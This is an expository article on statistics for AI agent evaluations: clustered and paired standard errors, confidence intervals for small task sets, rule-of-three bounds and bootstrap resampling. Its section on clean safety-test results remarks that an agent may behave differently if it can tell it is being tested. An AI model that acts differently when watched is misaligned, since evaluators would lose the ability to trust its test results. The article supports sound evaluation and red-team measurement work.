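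Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that similar results within a family do not by themselves make clustering necessary. They argue that whether clustering is needed depends on how the researcher chose the data and on the population the claim is about. Adjusting for sampling makes sense when that population contains clusters missing from the sample.

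In one of their simulations, a treatment had opposite effects in the two halves of a population with 100 clusters. They sampled individuals at random from the whole population, so every cluster was represented. The ordinary standard error of 0.004 was correct, while the clustered one was 0.100.

The evaluator therefore has to decide whether the claim extends to new families. If a company wants to know how an agent will do in its own five codebases, and the tasks are a random sample of the work in each, the families are fixed and clustering by codebase would exaggerate the uncertainty. If the claim is about codebases in general, the five are a small sample and clustering is needed. The evaluator can't decide this from the results alone, because it depends on which families the reader cares about.

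### Four standard errors for one difference

The 20-point difference between agents A and B can have at least four standard errors, all calculated from the same 100 runs:

| Calculation | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs independent | 0.098 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| Task averages, unpaired | 0.191 | 1.05 | 0.31 |
| Task averages, paired | 0.119 | 1.68 | 0.13 |
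| Ten tasks fixed | 0.062 | 3.24 | 0.001 |

The first row uses √(0.62 × 0.38/50 + 0.42 × 0.58/50), which would be correct if A had attempted 50 different tasks once each and B another 50. There were only ten tasks, and the result is just below the conventional 0.05 threshold because the formula treats repeated runs as separate tasks, not because of anything about the agents.

The unpaired calculation treats each task average as one observation. These averages have a variance of 0.200 for A and 0.164 for B, so the standard error is √((0.200 + 0.164)/10). This calculation would be correct if the agents had attempted separate sets of ten tasks, but it does not account for both agents attempting the same ten.

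The paired analysis uses the ten differences, which are 0, 0, 0.4, 0.8, 0, 0.6, 0.6, −0.4, 0 and 0. Their variance is 0.142. Dividing by ten gives 0.0142, and the square root of that is the standard error, 0.119. The p-value comes from a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because ten differences give only a rough estimate of the standard error. Confidence intervals from so few tasks can still be unreliable.

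The last calculation includes only run noise. The average variance within a task is 0.070 for A and 0.120 for B, so the variance of the difference is (0.070 + 0.120)/50 = 0.0038. A task on which an agent succeeded in all five runs adds nothing to this estimate, but as Milletarì and Kundu point out, five successes don't prove that the agent would always succeed. Dividing by T − 1 instead of T when calculating each task's variance corrects the resulting underestimate on average, though not necessarily in any one evaluation.

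The paired variance of 0.0142 thus consists of 0.0038 from the runs and 0.0104 from the tasks. With unlimited runs on the same ten tasks, the run part would disappear and the paired standard error would fall from 0.119 to 0.102. If the difference stayed at 20 points, the p-value would still be about 0.08. With one run per task instead of five, the run part would be 0.0190, larger than the task part, which fits Wang's finding. Choosing the numbers of tasks and runs is largely a matter of balancing the two parts.

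The paired and fixed-task results can both be right because their standard errors measure different kinds of variation. The fixed-task standard error describes how much the difference between A and B would vary if both attempted these ten tasks again, while the paired standard error describes how much it would vary with ten new tasks from the same population. There is strong evidence that A is better on these ten tasks, but the evidence that A is better across the population is suggestive at most.

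The same figures give a rough estimate of how often a second evaluation would put B ahead. Two independent evaluations typically differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which is 9 points with the same tasks and 17 with new ones. Under a normal approximation, B would come out ahead about 1% of the time with the same tasks and about 12% with new ones.

Pass@k and pass^k need the same treatment, and Milletarì and Kundu extend their method to both by calculating the score for each task before averaging. In the example, A's lead in pass^5 is also 20 points, with a paired standard error of 13 points. The agents have the same pass@5 score, but the standard error of the difference is 15 points, so the tie is weak evidence that they are equally good.

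### Are the tasks a sample?

Psychologists debated this problem decades before AI benchmarks existed. An experimenter who finds that people respond differently to three nouns and three verbs usually wants to make a claim about nouns and verbs in general. Making that claim while treating the six words as fixed is called the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy.

In *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) looked for this fallacy in brain imaging. In 63 of 100 randomly chosen experiments, the researchers had used several stimuli and clearly meant to generalize beyond them. Westfall and colleagues reanalyzed a range of datasets, treating the stimuli as a random sample, and found that the standard method had inflated most test statistics by 50% to 200%.

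Their simulations also show that the mistake does the most harm when a few items are repeated many times. With moderate variation between stimuli, treating the stimuli as a sample reduced the standardized effect by 67% for 64 participants and 16 stimuli, compared with 17% for 16 participants and 64 stimuli. An agentic evaluation with many runs on a few tasks has the same structure as the worst case.

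Wang makes the same argument for language models and criticizes the original Terminal-Bench paper for basing its confidence intervals only on variation between runs. Wang accepts treating the questions as fixed only when answering those particular questions is the goal, as in a driving test with a published list of questions or an attempt to solve particular open problems in mathematics.

*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (2026) treats a fixed set of tasks as the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark and for comparing two models on the same problems. Anyone who repeated such an evaluation would use the same problems, so differences in their difficulty are not sampling noise. Counting those differences as noise also makes the result too imprecise for its purpose. NIST found that the usual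 standard error, calculated from the spread of scores across questions, makes intervals for accuracy on the benchmark itself too wide.

A more basic objection is that nobody drew the tasks at random. Benchmark developers write tasks, collect them from convenient sources and discard those that are ambiguous or too easy. There is no list of all possible tasks to sample from, so it isn't obvious what "repeating the evaluation with new tasks" would mean. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (2026) raises this problem for the agents on a leaderboard. Without a list to sample from, or a good reason to treat the entries as interchangeable with future ones, the results describe only the agents that took part. The same reasoning applies to tasks.

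Hardy and colleagues define the population as the tasks that the same construction and grading process could have produced. This definition is coherent, since a benchmark team could usually write another 50 tasks by the same methods. It is also limited, and they add that generalizing to similar benchmark tasks doesn't show that the benchmark represents real-world use. Milletarì and Kundu likewise describe random sampling as a modeling assumption, and warn that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

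The objection is a good reason to distrust the sampled-task standard error, but it doesn't justify using the fixed-task one for a general claim. Leaving out variation between tasks amounts to assuming that A's advantage would be the same on any other set of tasks, and in the example it already ranges from −40 to +80 points across ten tasks. When tasks are hand-picked, the sampled-task standard error may be too large if the developers deliberately covered many kinds of work, and is probably too small if they took most tasks from a few sources. It never includes the bias that arises when the tasks are systematically easier, tidier or better specified than the work people want done.

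Sometimes evaluators do sample at random, for instance when they save money by running 50 tasks from a benchmark of 500. If the claim is about those 500, the task part should be 10% smaller than the formula gives, because the sample includes a tenth of them. For claims about professional work, *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) similarly recommends sampling real tasks by a written rule and scoring them against independently prepared criteria. Adding more benchmark questions improves precision but doesn't replace this sampling and scoring.

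Readers need to know whether a standard error treats the tasks as fixed or as a sample from a larger set. Milletarì and Kundu tested a Qwen model on 104 banking-support tasks before and after further training. Its success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, and they report a gain of 14.5 points with a standard error of 1.2, without specifying whether the tasks are fixed. If that standard error included variation between tasks, the changes on individual tasks would have a standard deviation of only about 12 points. This is hard to reconcile with the 28 tasks on which the model got worse, so the 1.2 points probably cover only variation between runs. If so, the gain on these 104 tasks is beyond reasonable doubt, but the standard error for banking-support tasks in general would be larger.

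## Confidence intervals for one agent with few tasks

Most evaluators turn a standard error into a 95% confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors. They rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution, even if the individual observations do not. A normally distributed estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true value 95% of the time. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and the approximation can be poor for pass-or-fail results on a few dozen tasks.

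The simplest case is an agent that attempts N tasks once each and solves k of them. If the tasks are a random sample, every result is an independent trial with the same success probability p, which is the agent's pass@1 on the whole population of tasks. Differences in difficulty don't break this assumption, because each trial includes the chance of drawing an easy or a hard task. With the observed rate p̂ = k/N, the usual interval is

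$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}.$$

Statisticians call it the Wald interval.

### Where the usual interval fails

If an agent fails all ten of its tasks, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the normal-approximation interval runs from 0% to 0%. This excludes every success rate above 0%, even though an agent that solves 20% of such tasks would fail ten in a row about 11% of the time. The interval also has zero width when the agent solves all ten tasks.

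The interval can also include impossible values. With ten tasks, it extends below 0% if the agent solves one or two, and above 100% if the agent solves eight or nine. For nine, it runs from 71% to 109%. Cutting it off at 100% changes only how it looks, because the true rate can't be higher than that anyway.

In real evaluations, the usual intervals can have zero width or extend beyond the range of possible scores. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports intervals of both kinds for a mathematics competition with 15 problems and for a 20-question test of tool use, in which agents spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter.

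This happens because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed success rate as if it were the true rate. When an agent with a low true rate scores even lower by chance, the estimated standard error shrinks too, so the interval is narrowest when the estimate is furthest below the true rate. The distribution of scores is also lopsided near 0% and 100%, unlike a normal distribution.

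### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from the true rate. It contains every rate p for which the observed score lies within 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/N). Solving for p gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

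The middle of the Wilson interval is slightly closer to 50% than the observed score, as if the evaluator had added about four trials, half of them successes. This shift gets smaller as the number of trials grows. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives an example in which a success rate of 88% in 30 trials has a usual interval of 76% to 100% and a Wilson interval of 72% to 96%. With 300 trials, the limits of the two intervals differ by only half a percentage point.

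The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its upper limit is the success rate at which k or fewer successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which k or more would have that probability. Both limits are quantiles of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions for quantities between 0 and 1. If B(q; a, b) is the value below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the interval is

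$$\big[\,B(0.025;\,k,\,N-k+1),\;\; B(0.975;\,k+1,\,N-k)\,\big],$$

with a lower limit of 0 when k = 0 and an upper limit of 1 when k = N. Its coverage is at least 95% whatever the true rate. To guarantee this, it has to be wider than necessary at most rates, since the number of successes can only be a whole number.

The third option is a Bayesian credible interval. The analyst starts with a uniform prior, which makes every success rate from 0 to 1 equally probable. After k successes in N trials, the posterior is Beta(k + 1, N − k + 1), and the middle 95% of it is

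$$\big[\,B(0.025;\,k+1,\,N-k+1),\;\; B(0.975;\,k+1,\,N-k+1)\,\big].$$

An agent that fails all 10 of its tasks could still have a success rate of more than one in four. With 0 successes in 10 trials, the Wilson upper limit is z²/(N + z²) = 3.84/13.84, or 28%. The Clopper-Pearson limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/10), or 31%, and the beta posterior limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/11), or 28%.

| Successes in 10 trials | Usual interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
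|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% |
| 6 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% |
| 9 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55% to 100% | 59% to 98% |

With no successes, the beta posterior interval starts at 0.2% because it leaves out 2.5% of the probability at each end. It therefore excludes a rate of exactly zero, even though that rate fits the data perfectly. The shortest range that holds 95% of the posterior runs from 0% to 24%.

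### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage with simulated evaluations, in which the true success rate is known. They drew 100 success rates from a uniform distribution and, for each one, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). They repeated this experiment of 80,000 simulated evaluations five times. For every evaluation, they calculated several kinds of interval and checked whether each contained the true rate.

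The usual nominal 95% interval contained the true rate less than 95% of the time at every sample size. With 100 questions, its coverage was 92.5%, and the shortfall was larger in smaller samples. Wilson and beta posterior intervals had close to the right coverage throughout, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or beta posterior intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also favors Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail results on 15 to 100 items, based on later simulations.

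These figures are averages over success rates from 0% to 100%, and averaging this way affects the result. When all success rates are equally likely, so are all scores from 0 to N on N questions. An agent then gets every question right or every question wrong in 2/(N + 1) of evaluations, which is half of them with three questions, 18% with ten and 2% with 100. The usual interval misses the true rate in all these cases, which explain most of its shortfall at 100 questions. They would be rarer for agents with success rates near 50%.

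The averaging also favors the Bayesian interval, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval used as its prior. When the two match, a 95% credible interval must have exactly 95% coverage on average. Its good result in the main experiment therefore doesn't show how it performs when the prior is wrong.

Bowyer and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first drew the true rates from three narrower distributions, centered on 17%, 50% and 83%, while the analysis still assumed a uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were too wide, which is the safer error, but the excess width shrank as the number of questions grew. They then fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, simulated 3,000 evaluations for each, and got much the same results. Anglin also used fixed true rates, from 50% to 95%, and found the usual interval among the least accurate methods.

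No interval has exactly 95% coverage at every true rate. If an agent with a true rate of 95% attempts 11 tasks, it solves all of them 57% of the time. The usual interval then has zero width and misses the true rate, so its coverage is only 43%. For the same agent and number of tasks, Wilson and beta posterior intervals have 90% coverage, and Clopper-Pearson has 98%. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for repeated runs of one agent and describes their coverage as close to 95% with as few as three runs. That is true on average across true rates, but with three runs and a true rate of 95%, coverage is 86%. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice for an evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95%, although its intervals are wider.

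The usual intervals for the difference between two models also had too little coverage in small samples, whether or not the models answered the same questions. Replacing 1.96 with the larger value from a t distribution improved coverage when the models answered separate sets of questions, but with very few questions the intervals became too wide to be of much use. For models tested on the same questions, a Bayesian method that allows for the correlation between their results performed best. Its advantage over the usual paired interval was small when the models were equally good and grew with the difference between them.

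### Several runs on each task

All three intervals require independent trials, which repeated runs on one task are not. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this situation with questions in clusters. Each cluster had its own success rate θ_t, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\big).$$

A small d means the clusters differ a lot. The intraclass correlation in this model is 1/(d + 1), and it was above 0.59 in half of the simulated evaluations. Agents have similar intraclass correlations in practice, so the simulation is a reasonable guide to an evaluation with several runs per task.

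The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and simple beta intervals all failed to reach the right coverage because they assume the questions are independent. Intervals based on Miller's clustered standard error also failed in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at all sizes. To fit it, Bowyer and colleagues drew 10,000 pairs of θ and d from their priors and weighted each pair by the probability it gave to the observed results. They then resampled the pairs by weight and took the middle 95% of the θ values. The method again had the advantage of a prior that matched the simulation, but its coverage stayed close to correct when they changed the distribution of θ or held θ fixed. Hierarchical Bayesian models extend this approach to many related quantities.

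An evaluator can also adapt the Wilson interval. Anglin found that intervals for nested data are accurate only with an effective sample size in place of the number of observations and a t distribution with the appropriate degrees of freedom in place of the normal one. Agent A's 50 runs in the invented example have a design effect of 3.9, so their effective sample size is about 13. Ten tasks give nine degrees of freedom, so the critical value is 2.26 instead of 1.96. The interval for A's 62% is then 32% to 85%, compared with 48% to 74% if the evaluator treats all 50 runs as independent. For B's 42%, it is 19% to 68% instead of 29% to 56%.

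### What zero observed failures show

In a safety test, evaluators often hope to see no failures at all. If an agent fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at the 95% level:

$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

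This approximation is called the "rule of three". Medical researchers use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. For ten trials, the rule gives 30% and the exact formula gives 26%. Both are lower than Clopper-Pearson's 31% because they put the whole 5% error on one side. This makes sense when only the upper limit matters. For a 99% limit, 4.6 replaces the 3.

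In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this reasoning to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful output. Zero harmful responses to 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, give an upper limit of 0.57%, and zero in 2,100 give 0.14%. Whether a limit is low enough depends on the harm. A model that responds harmfully to 1% of prompts would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 520, but a model with a 0.1% rate would pass 59% of the time. Reducing the second model's chance of passing below 5% would take 2,995 prompts.

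The number of independent trials can be much smaller than the number of runs. Suppose an agent completes 100 runs, ten on each of ten tasks, without a harmful action. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3%, which is valid for the average failure rate on those ten tasks. For other tasks of the same kind, the limit depends on how similar the runs on one task are. If all runs on the same task always had the same outcome, the 100 runs would count as only ten trials and the limit would be 26%. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and the beta model for clusters, the limit would be about 10%. The evaluator can't estimate the correlation from these results because they contain no variation, and must instead take it from other evaluations or make a cautious assumption.

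What counts as a trial can also be unclear in published results. Kaur discusses Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced a response that the evaluators judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts is 0.3% to 3.1%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, and the report didn't give the number of harmful responses, so readers can't calculate the rate per response. In adaptive testing, an expert may send a hundred messages, each based on the previous replies. Kaur counts the whole attempt as one trial, since another expert might have sent different messages from the start.

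The meaning of a clean result also depends on whether the test could have detected a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who see no side effects to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part, and for how long. If an automatic check catches only half of an agent's harmful actions, 3/n is the limit on the rate of detected harmful actions, and the limit on the rate of all harmful actions is 6/n. These limits apply only to situations like those in the test. An agent may behave differently with other requests, or if it can tell that it is being tested.

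### Comparing an interval with a threshold

Some developers' safety policies require extra precautions once a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities passes a set value. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) consider a threshold of 25% in *HiBayES*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. A score of 75% is clearly above it, but they ask whether a developer should treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. The score alone can't settle such close cases because it doesn't include a measure of its uncertainty.

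Suppose an agent solves 12 of 50 tasks, with one run each. It scores 24%, with a Wilson interval of 14% to 37%. One more success would give a score of 26% and an interval of 16% to 40%. The two scores fall on opposite sides of the 25% threshold, but the evidence is almost the same. With a uniform prior, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds 25% is 48% after 12 successes and 61% after 13.

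On this test, the whole Wilson interval lies below 25% only if the agent solves six or fewer tasks, and above 25% only if it solves 19 or more. Between 7 and 18 successes, the result is inconclusive and the decision depends on who carries the burden of proof. An agent with 12 successes would face precautions under a policy that requires them unless the upper limit is below 25%, but not under one that requires them only when the lower limit is above 25%. The first policy is more suitable when missing a dangerous capability would do much more harm than taking unnecessary precautions.

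With ten tasks, no result could satisfy the stricter policy, because the upper limit is 28% even if the agent fails all ten. The usual interval would give an upper limit of 0% in that case, so the agent would appear to be safely below the threshold.

The choice of target quantity can also change the decision. Agent B's adapted Wilson interval, 19% to 68%, includes the 25% threshold, so its 50 runs don't show that it is above the threshold on tasks of this kind. Treating the runs as independent gives 29% to 56%, which would wrongly place B above the threshold. But if the policy concerns only these ten tasks, the fixed-task interval applies, and at about 32% to 52% B has passed the threshold.

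## Bootstrapping: estimating uncertainty by resampling

Every interval so far has come from a formula for a particular kind of score. The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated calculation. A program imitates repetitions of the whole evaluation by drawing new datasets from the results that the evaluators already have. For the difference between agents A and B, the procedure is:

1. Draw a resample, which is a dataset of the original size taken from the observed results with replacement. Some results appear in it more than once and others not at all.
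2. Calculate the difference between the agents' scores in the resample.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, for instance 10,000.
4. Sort the differences. The range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is an approximate 95% confidence interval, called the percentile interval.

The standard deviation of the resampled differences is the bootstrap standard error. Older advice was that 1,000 resamples are enough for an interval. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) recommends 10,000 for routine use, because two people who analyze the same data shouldn't get different answers by chance. More resamples reduce only this computational noise. The resampled differences center on the observed difference of 20 points, so adding more can't bring that estimate closer to the true difference.

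### Four ways to resample

When there are several runs per task, the analyst has to decide what to draw in step 1. *Bootstrapping Clustered Data in R using lmeresampler* (2021) gives the general rule that resampling should imitate how the data arose. There are at least four ways to do the draw, and they support different claims.

To resample all runs, the program draws 50 runs from A's 50 and 50 from B's 50, ignoring which task each run came from. This imitates an evaluation in which each run is on a separate task, so it repeats the mistake of counting runs as if they were tasks.

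To resample runs within tasks, the program keeps all ten tasks and, for each one, draws five runs from A's five and five from B's five. Both agents always succeeded on task 1, so every resample has the same result there. The interval supports a claim about these ten tasks only. Agarwal and colleagues resample training runs this way within each Atari game. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) likewise resample test images within each dataset of an image benchmark.

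To resample tasks, the program draws ten tasks with replacement and includes all of a task's runs by both agents each time it is drawn. One resample might include task 4 twice, leave out task 5, and include the other eight tasks once each, which puts A ahead by 28 points. This method, also called the cluster bootstrap, supports a claim about tasks like these. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, uses it because runs on the same task had an intraclass correlation of 0.48 in a pilot.

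A two-stage, or hierarchical, bootstrap resamples tasks and then runs. The program draws ten tasks, then five runs per agent within each. If it draws task 4 twice, it draws a separate set of runs each time. Analysts use this method to support the same claim about tasks in general.

| What the program resamples | Bootstrap standard error | Approximate 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.098 | 1 to 39 |
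| Runs within tasks | 0.055 | 9 to 31 |
| Tasks | 0.113 | −2 to 42 |
| Tasks, then runs | 0.126 | −5 to 45 |
| (Paired t interval, for comparison) | 0.119 | −7 to 47 |

Each bootstrap interval in the table is the observed difference plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors. Percentile intervals can have slightly different limits because the resampled differences in this example are always multiples of 2 points.

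Evaluators can check such an interval by comparing an agent with itself. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports testing an unchanged setup twice on the same customer-service tasks, three days apart. Both runs had the same success rate, and resampling tasks gave an interval of −7.0 to 7.3 points for the difference. The paper therefore treats differences of a few points on these tasks as run-to-run variation, even when their intervals exclude zero.

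### Why few tasks make the interval too narrow

The bootstrap interval is 18% narrower than the paired t interval, although both methods treat the ten tasks as a random sample. This is partly because the bootstrap treats the ten observed differences as the whole population. Their variance is then 0.128 instead of the 0.142 obtained by dividing by N − 1, which makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(9/10), or 0.95. The percentile interval also does not account for uncertainty in the standard error. It extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side, while the t interval extends 2.26, which narrows it by a further factor of 0.87.

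According to Hesterberg, with ten observations, an interval with both faults misses the true value 4.8% of the time on each side instead of 2.5%, so its coverage is about 90%. Coverage is about 93% with 20 observations and 94% with 40. These figures are for normally distributed data, and skewed results can make coverage worse.

The analyst can use the same calculation to correct the interval. For ten observations, this means taking the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles of the resampled differences instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th. In the example, the interval returns to about −7 to 47. For a plain success rate, the t formula is simpler and gives the same result, but the wider percentiles also help with scores that have no simple formula.

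When resampling is done within groups, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor that depends on the size of each group, not on the total sample size. Hesterberg taught a course for a British government department whose survey of welfare fraud had two people in each group, which would have made the bootstrap standard error 29% too small. Resampling runs within tasks has the same problem. With five runs per task, the standard error is too small by a factor of √(4/5), so the interval of 9 to 31 points should be about 8 to 32. With one run per task, the method fails completely because every resample is identical.

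With very few groups, a 95% bootstrap interval can contain the true value much less than 95% of the time. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares two ways of training agents, with three training runs each, and resamples the training runs before the test items. All its intervals exclude zero. If only the three training runs were resampled, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) would contain the worst run three times. Because a 95% interval cuts off only the lowest 2.5% of resamples, its lower limit would be the worst of the three results. The interval would then exclude zero whenever all three results favored the same method, which happens a quarter of the time when the methods are equally good. The paper notes that coverage is only approximate with three training runs, and relies more on all nine comparisons favoring the same method.

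### Counting run noise twice

Resampling whole tasks captures the variation from both tasks and runs, because the differences observed on the tasks already include run noise. The runs within each task therefore don't need to be resampled separately. *Bootstrap of means under stratified sampling* (2007) shows mathematically that resampling whole groups with their original data correctly estimates the variance of a mean when there are many groups.

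Drawing new runs within each task then adds run noise again. With many tasks, the average bootstrap variance is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_D^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{T}\right)+\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{T-1}{T}\cdot\frac{\sigma_w^2}{T},$$

where σ_w² is now the sum of the two agents' variances within a task. The first part is the correct variance, and the second is the extra run noise. With five runs per task, run noise counts 1.8 times. With one run it counts only once, since there is nothing to resample within a task.

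In the example, the extra noise raises the variance from 0.0128 to 0.0158. The interval from resampling both levels is closer to the t interval than the one from resampling tasks alone, but only because the double counting partly cancels the shortfall from having few tasks. With 50 tasks of the same kind, the shortfall would almost disappear but the double counting would remain, making the standard error about 9% too large.

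*AgentHPOBench* (2026), a test of how well agents tune machine-learning programs, makes the opposite assumption. It resamples tasks within each research category and runs some agents only once per task. It describes its intervals as measuring sensitivity to the choice of tasks, not variation between runs. This description is more cautious than necessary, because independent luck on each task already contributes to the spread of the scores. The intervals do leave out anything that affects a whole round of testing, such as a slow server.

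Drawing the same run more than once causes another problem. *Rank Intraclass Correlation for Clustered Data* (2023) warns that duplicates make the observations in a group look more alike than they are, especially in small groups, and recommends resampling only whole groups. Duplicates can also distort scores over several attempts. Agent B solved task 4 once in five runs, so its pass@5 on that task is 100%. A resample of those five runs omits the one success 33% of the time, and pass@5 drops to 0%. Over all ten tasks, B's resampled pass@5 averages 63%, down from the observed 70%, while A's stays at 70%. Resampling runs therefore turns a tie into a 7-point lead for A. Resampling whole tasks avoids this error because it leaves each task's pass@5 unchanged.

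### The Meta study of computer-use agents

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues at Meta apply the hierarchical bootstrap to a benchmark of 15 mobile apps, including email, banking and food delivery. Each app has between 14 and 58 scenarios, such as sending money to someone. A scenario can appear in many configurations, which vary its details (like the amount and recipient), the data stored in the app, the visual theme and the starting screen. The agent attempts each sampled configuration several times.

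The program draws scenarios with replacement within each app. For each scenario, it then resamples the values of every feature that varies, and finally it resamples the runs. It averages the results within each app and then over the 15 apps, so every app counts equally, however many scenarios it has. It never resamples the apps, because the team chose them deliberately. The interval therefore applies to new scenarios in these 15 apps. If the apps differ widely, an agent's score on a sixteenth app could fall well outside the interval.

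To check coverage, D'Oro and colleagues simulated evaluations with 15 apps, eight scenarios per app, 27 configurations per scenario and three runs per configuration. They based the amount of variation on their real results. True success rates had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points across scenarios within an app and about 5 points across configurations within a scenario. Coverage was 17% when the bootstrap resampled only runs, 56% when it also resampled configurations, and 95% when it resampled scenarios as well. The simulation had 200 repetitions, so the last figure has a margin of error of about 3 points.

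The result depends on how much the scenarios differ. In another simulation, with no true differences between scenarios or configurations, the full hierarchical bootstrap had 100% coverage, and its intervals were nearly five times as wide as those from resampling runs alone. Run noise was the only source of variation, and the full bootstrap added it again at each level. Resampling only runs gave 86% coverage, close to the 89% expected from the shortfall with three runs. The full bootstrap still had 100% coverage when the standard deviation was 8 points across scenarios and 3 points across configurations.

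The first simulation is probably more realistic for a single agent's score, since agents usually find some tasks much harder than others. Comparisons of two similar agents are more like the second, because shared difficulty cancels and run noise makes up more of the remaining variation. A hierarchical bootstrap of the difference between their scores may hide a real improvement.

D'Oro and colleagues also tested real models and found that the intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped, while GPT-5.4 was clearly behind. They conclude that the difference between the first two is not statistically meaningful, but overlap alone is weak evidence for this. Longjohn and colleagues point out that two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant. For graphs, they use 83.4% intervals, so that checking for overlap is roughly equivalent to a test at the 5% level. It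 is better to calculate the difference between the models within each resample and report an interval for that difference.

### Coverage with 15 to 100 tasks

Arawjo is much less favorable to the bootstrap. The study simulated evaluations of 15 to 100 items, with one run per item, scored as pass or fail, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, or as a rating from 1 to 5. The table gives the coverage, in percent, of nominal 95% intervals for pass-or-fail results. It compares the percentile bootstrap with the Wilson interval for one agent, and with a method by Bonett and Price for two agents on the same items.

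| Number of items | 15 | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, bootstrap | 69.4 | 79.7 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 91.4 |
| One agent, Wilson | 95.6 | 95.9 | 95.2 | 96.0 | 94.6 |
| Two agents, bootstrap | 62.9 | 76.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 88.6 |
| Two agents, Bonett-Price | 99.2 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 96.7 |

The bootstrap does so badly here partly because the simulation includes many agents with very low or very high success rates. Seven of the twelve success rates for single agents were at most 10% or at least 90%. An agent with a 2% success rate has a 74% chance of failing all 15 tasks. Every resample then contains only failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%.

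Arawjo also drew small subsets from real models' results on large benchmarks and used the score on the full benchmark as the true value. For one model, the bootstrap had 85.5% coverage with 15 items, 90.9% with 30 and 95.3% with 100. Coverage therefore also fell short in small samples of real results, but by less than in the main simulation.

The bootstrap worked better on continuous scores and ratings. For the difference between two agents on a continuous score, the percentile bootstrap had 91.7% coverage with 15 items and 94.5% with 100. The smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled value, had 95% to 96% coverage in such comparisons. Arawjo generally advises against it because its intervals tend to become too wide as the sample grows. Most other bootstrap methods, including the more elaborate ones that correct for bias and skew, produced overconfident intervals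 in most conditions. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items.

The alternatives Arawjo recommends depend on the data. They include the Wilson interval for one agent's pass rate and the Bonett-Price method for comparing two agents, A and B, with one pass-or-fail result each per task. The Bonett-Price method adds an imaginary task that only A solves and another that only B solves, then applies the usual paired formula. If, out of 50 tasks, only A solves eight and only B solves three, A's observed lead is 10 percentage points, and the interval runs from −4 to 23. For continuous scores, Arawjo recommends a t interval on a log-odds scale, which keeps the limits for an average score between 0 and 1. For differences between ratings, Arawjo recommends a Bayesian interval.

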